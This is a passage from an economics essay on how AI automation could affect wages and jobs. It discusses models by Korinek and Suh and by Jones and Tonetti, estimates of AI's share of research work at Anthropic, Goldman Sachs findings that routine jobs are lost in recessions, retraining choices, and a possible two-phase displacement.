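All workers in this model are identical and can move to any remaining task immediately. Nobody is unemployed, and everyone's pay rises and falls together. Real occupations would reach their peaks at different times, so some workers' pay would fall while the average was still rising. But the model also fixes the number of machines, which makes pay fall too early. In reality, people would build more machines as the profits from them rose.

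When Korinek and Suh let people save and invest, pay depends on a race between automation and the building of machines. They start from an economy in which machines already do 61 per cent of tasks and workers receive 66 per cent of income, and simulate four futures:

- Machines take over 1 per cent of the remaining tasks each year. Pay and output both grow by about 2 per cent a year for good.
- Machines can do everything after 20 years. Pay grows slightly and then collapses before they reach the last task.
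- Machines can do everything after five years, and the collapse comes after about three. By the model's values, pay falls to a little over a third of its starting level.
- Machines quickly take over a large share of tasks, but some stay out of reach. Pay collapses and starts to recover around the ninth year, when there are enough machines to make people scarce again.

With the same values, and a supply of human tasks that never quite runs out, pay keeps growing in the long run if automation removes less than about 18 per cent of the remaining tasks each year. Pay grows fastest when the rate is 9 per cent, so slowing automation would raise pay growth if the rate were higher than that and reduce it if the rate were lower. These percentages are far too high to use as a guide, because they are based on an economy that could expand its stock of machines by 18 per cent a year. If the stock could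 grow by only 5 per cent a year, pay would collapse at any automation rate above 5 per cent.

### Why the remaining work might keep its value

Optimists reply that some work will stay with people and that better machines elsewhere will make it more valuable. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) uses farming to make this case. Between 80 and 90 per cent of American workers farmed in the 18th century, and fewer than 2 per cent do now. Machines replaced almost all of those jobs, yet real income per worker is about 25 times higher and workers still receive about two-thirds of national income.

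Machines that are very good at a task make its output cheap, so people spend most of their money on other things. Corn costs about 10 cents a pound at the farm gate, while a one-pound bag of corn chips costs about $4. Much of the difference pays for drivers, factory staff and shelf stackers. Although computers are everywhere, American business investment in computer equipment and software peaks at about 4 per cent of GDP. Spending shifts towards services in which productivity hardly improves, such as nursing and restaurant meals, a pattern economists call Baumol's cost disease. If AI wrote software for almost nothing, more of the economy's income would go to work that still needed people.

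The essay attaches three conditions. First, the machines must be much better than people, since so-so automation takes jobs without making anything much cheaper. Second, displaced workers must be able to move into the remaining work, which is harder if automation is fast. English farm labourers rioted and broke threshing machines in 1830 after the machines took their winter work, but there was little or no rioting where other jobs were available. Third, some work must remain. The essay treats full automation as far off, because machines would have to excel at all physical work as well as all thinking, and people would have to want robots to serve them in almost everything.

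Jones and Tonetti (2026) quantify a similar argument in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* In their model every task is a "weak link", so output can never exceed what the slowest task allows. They estimate that American machines have improved at least 5 percentage points a year faster than workers. If a small set of tasks always stays with people, workers' share of income rises to 100 per cent in the long run, but growth slows to the rate at which people get better at those tasks. The estimates are preliminary, and Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT for the shares of tasks automated in the past.

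In their account of past growth, a firm switches a task to a machine when the machine costs the same as a worker, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes later, as the machine keeps improving faster than a worker would have. Workers lose the task at once, while the extra demand from cheaper output builds up over years. If the next wave comes soon, it displaces people before the productivity gains from the last one have created many jobs for them.

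The two sides disagree more about facts than about economics. Korinek and Suh also treat tasks as weak links, and the ten-machine case in their table matches the optimists' prediction until machines can do about four-fifths of the work. After that, the outcome depends on whether some tasks stay beyond what machines can do and how quickly people build machines for the rest. Farm workers' descendants had generations to move into factory and office jobs that farm machines couldn't do. AI may be able to do the jobs that displaced workers move into next.

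High pay at the bottleneck also gives firms a reason to automate it, as in the invoice example. Jones and Tonetti assume in their estimates that firms are more likely to automate tasks that make up a large share of costs. A bottleneck can therefore last only if it is hard to automate or if people insist on a human. Korinek and Suh find that if people chose to keep enough jobs for humans, such as those of judges and priests, pay could keep growing even when machines could do everything.

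A shortage of something other than labour could weaken the optimists' case. When Korinek and Suh add a fixed resource such as minerals, which receives a tenth of income, wages peak after about ten years even though some tasks always remain for people. The resource limits how many machines anyone can build, so labour never becomes scarce again. However, this version leaves out all technical progress except automation, and using the minerals more efficiently would postpone the peak.

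Even if the remaining work pays well, few people may have it. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, assume that a job needs a person as long as any of its core tasks does. In their model, as automation nears completion, total labour income can shrink because there are fewer jobs, while average pay in the surviving jobs holds steady or rises. For example, if a firm goes from 100 clerks on $30 an hour to 10 clerks on $40, average pay rises by a third but total pay falls by 87 per cent.

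### How far apart the waves are

AI research is an early test of how long difficult work stays with people, because it is highly skilled and AI companies can use their newest models on it before anyone else has them. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic estimated, using ratings by its own models, that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that Claude collaborated with people on more than 90 per cent of this work and was not fully autonomous in any part.

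On this evidence, people can go from leading a quarter of the work in a skilled job to supervising it within six months. Supervision then becomes the remaining work, and AI is improving at parts of that too. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a test in which Claude chose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. It matched the human researcher's judgement 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026.

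AI research also affects how soon later waves reach everyone else, because faster research produces better models sooner. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, examined Anthropic between August and October 2026. According to Globaia's summary, METR found that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI accounts for roughly 80 per cent of the increase. METR would not be surprised by a true speed-up of 1.3 or 3 times. AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), so outsiders cannot check the estimate.

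In its September measurements, Anthropic mentions a call by Amodei for AI developers to coordinate on the pace of development. In January he had called slowing it substantially untenable. Without such coordination, the interval between waves depends on how fast the technology improves and how quickly other employers adopt it, and most will adopt it more slowly than Anthropic. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that workers and policymakers will have more time if AI systems remain narrow, improve gradually and spread slowly.

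*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI is improving gradually but broadly. It doubles the size of the study that Krass described, to more than 6,000 text-based tasks. Graders judged whether a manager would accept the AI's answer without changes. For tasks that take a person an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from about 60 per cent in the second quarter of 2024 to more than 70 per cent by the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, success rates will reach 88 to 97 per cent by 2030, depending on how long the task takes.

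Mertens and colleagues found that AI's success rate fell only slightly as tasks got longer, whereas it would have fallen sharply if AI had been mastering one kind of task after another. The success rate was about 6.6 percentage points lower for a task that takes a person ten times as long. Because AI was improving by 8 to 10 points a year, its success rate on the longer task was only eight to ten months behind its rate on the shorter one.

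This helps with planning, because few people should find that AI has suddenly mastered their job. But automating the easiest work first gives people time only if AI takes much longer to master the harder work, and for text-based work the gap looks like only months. The gap may be much longer for purely physical tasks, which the study leaves out. An acceptable answer from AI is also some way short of a firm actually automating a job.

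### Layoffs that wait for a recession

The state of the economy also affects when waves arrive. Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, reports an October analysis by Goldman Sachs economist Joseph Briggs. Briggs found that the share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerk, secretary and machine operator, held steady while the economy grew. It dropped in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and did not recover afterwards.

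Briggs also examined 25 occupations that earlier technologies had disrupted, and found that employment in them fell by an extra 4 per cent over five years for every percentage point that national unemployment rose. One explanation, which Briggs's colleagues David Mericle and Pierfrancesco Mei cited in 2025, is that companies use recessions to restructure and lay off people in their less productive areas.

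If this pattern holds for AI, workers will be able to infer little from the time between waves about how long their jobs will last. A firm could own the software for years and keep its clerks until orders fell. Two waves of technology that became available years apart could then eliminate jobs in the same recession, when few other firms were hiring. Firms would also be less able to rely on attrition, since fewer people quit in a recession.

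Briggs estimates that AI could displace up to 9 per cent of workers, or about 15 million Americans, over a decade, and that slower hiring could lower employment by another 3 per cent. In August 2025 he had put the displaced share at 6 to 7 per cent, also assuming that AI raises productivity by 15 per cent. He first described the 15 million as workers who would be "reallocated to new positions", and later as displaced. The total is less certain than the finding about recessions.

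In its November forecast, Goldman expects larger effects after 2027. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* that layoffs stayed historically low that year. New claims for unemployment benefits averaged 195,000 a week in early November, the lowest on record. Employers were also hiring slowly, at 3.4 per cent of payrolls in September. Goldman expects this to last about another year and does not forecast a recession in 2027.

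Sceptics don't expect a later wave. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call AI a "normal technology", and Narayanan expects checking and supervision to grow as the core of a job shrinks. The writer Richard Hanania lists reasons why managers keep staff whom AI could replace, including having people to boss around and someone to share the blame. Managers can act on these reasons more easily when profits are healthy, which fits Goldman's pattern quite well.

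Some firms haven't waited for a recession to cut jobs. In February 2026, when layoffs across the economy were low, the payments company Block said AI tools would let it cut its staff from 10,000 to fewer than 6,000. The recession theory will be hard to judge until there is a recession. It would be wrong if jobs exposed to AI then fell no faster than other jobs, or recovered afterwards as other jobs did.

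### Retraining for the next job in line

Displaced workers are safest in occupations that will be automated late, but they tend to look for jobs close to their old ones. Hyundai's parts sorters, for example, could retrain as assemblers two years before the company plans to bring its robots into assembly.

The figures from Mertens and colleagues give a rough idea of how much time workers would gain by switching to different text-based work. Averaged over all the models tested, AI failed on 31 per cent of text tasks in installation, maintenance and repair jobs, its lowest rate, and on 50 per cent in legal jobs, its highest. Failure rates halve every 2.2 to 2.8 years. If they fall equally fast everywhere, the rate for legal tasks will reach 31 per cent in one and a half to two years. The retraining with the longest-lasting gains took one to three years of study, so a worker who retrained for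 legal work could finish at about the time its advantage ran out.

Physical work probably offers longer protection, which favours courses such as nursing, though crowding could lower the pay there.

Moving into a job that will later be automated does workers little harm if automation comes long enough afterward. In the 1920s and 1930s, dial telephones kept young American women from becoming telephone operators, and some of them became typists and secretaries instead. Secretaries are now among the routine workers on Goldman's chart, but the chart shows that the share of Americans in routine jobs first fell sharply in the early 1980s. A woman who became a secretary at 20 in 1930 would have been about 70 by then.

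No study appears to have followed retrained workers through a second wave of automation, so nobody knows how often they retrain for jobs that are automated next. Exposure scores are a limited guide to which jobs will last because they are based on what AI can do now. Wage insurance has the advantage of supporting people in whatever job they find, without requiring anyone to forecast which jobs are safe.

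### When the first wave looks harmless

If the first wave of automation causes little disruption, governments could conclude that they have nothing to prepare for. Leicht, in *AI & Jobs*, expects AI to affect jobs in two phases. In the first, AI outperforms people in some areas, workers move to other tasks or manage the AI, and the economy adjusts much as it did to earlier machines. The second begins when AI can do all the work without people in so many fields that displaced workers have too few other jobs to move into.

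Leicht guesses that about five years will separate the phases, because some work is hard to train AI for and political opposition will slow AI's spread. During that gap, people who warn about the second phase will seem to have been wrong, just when preparation matters most. Governments may also conclude that measures that worked in the first phase, such as wage insurance, will be enough for the second.

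The labour market of late 2026 fits the first phase, but it also fits a future with no second phase. Economic models offer little help in telling early whether a second phase is coming. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, output per person looks much the same for 75 years whether people keep some tasks for ever or machines take them all. In the ten-machine case of Korinek and Suh, pay and output rise together until machines can do about four-fifths of the tasks. Workers' share of income falls from 99 to 84 per cent while pay is still rising, which gives a little warning, but in a real economy that share also moves for other reasons, such as changes in bargaining power.

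Leicht wants governments to collect more detailed data on automation and to make AI companies disclose how customers use their models. He notes that Anthropic's published usage data leaves out business customers, who are more likely to automate whole tasks. He still supports ordinary help for displaced workers, and thinks even people who are sure a larger shock is coming should support it, because it reduces hardship now and the anger that could make later decisions worse.

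Collecting better data would cost little even if the second phase never came. Larger measures, such as a new way to distribute income, would be expensive if adopted too early, so a government might pass them in advance and have them take effect when an indicator crossed a threshold. Unemployment would be a poor indicator, because in Korinek and Suh's model everyone still has a job when pay collapses.
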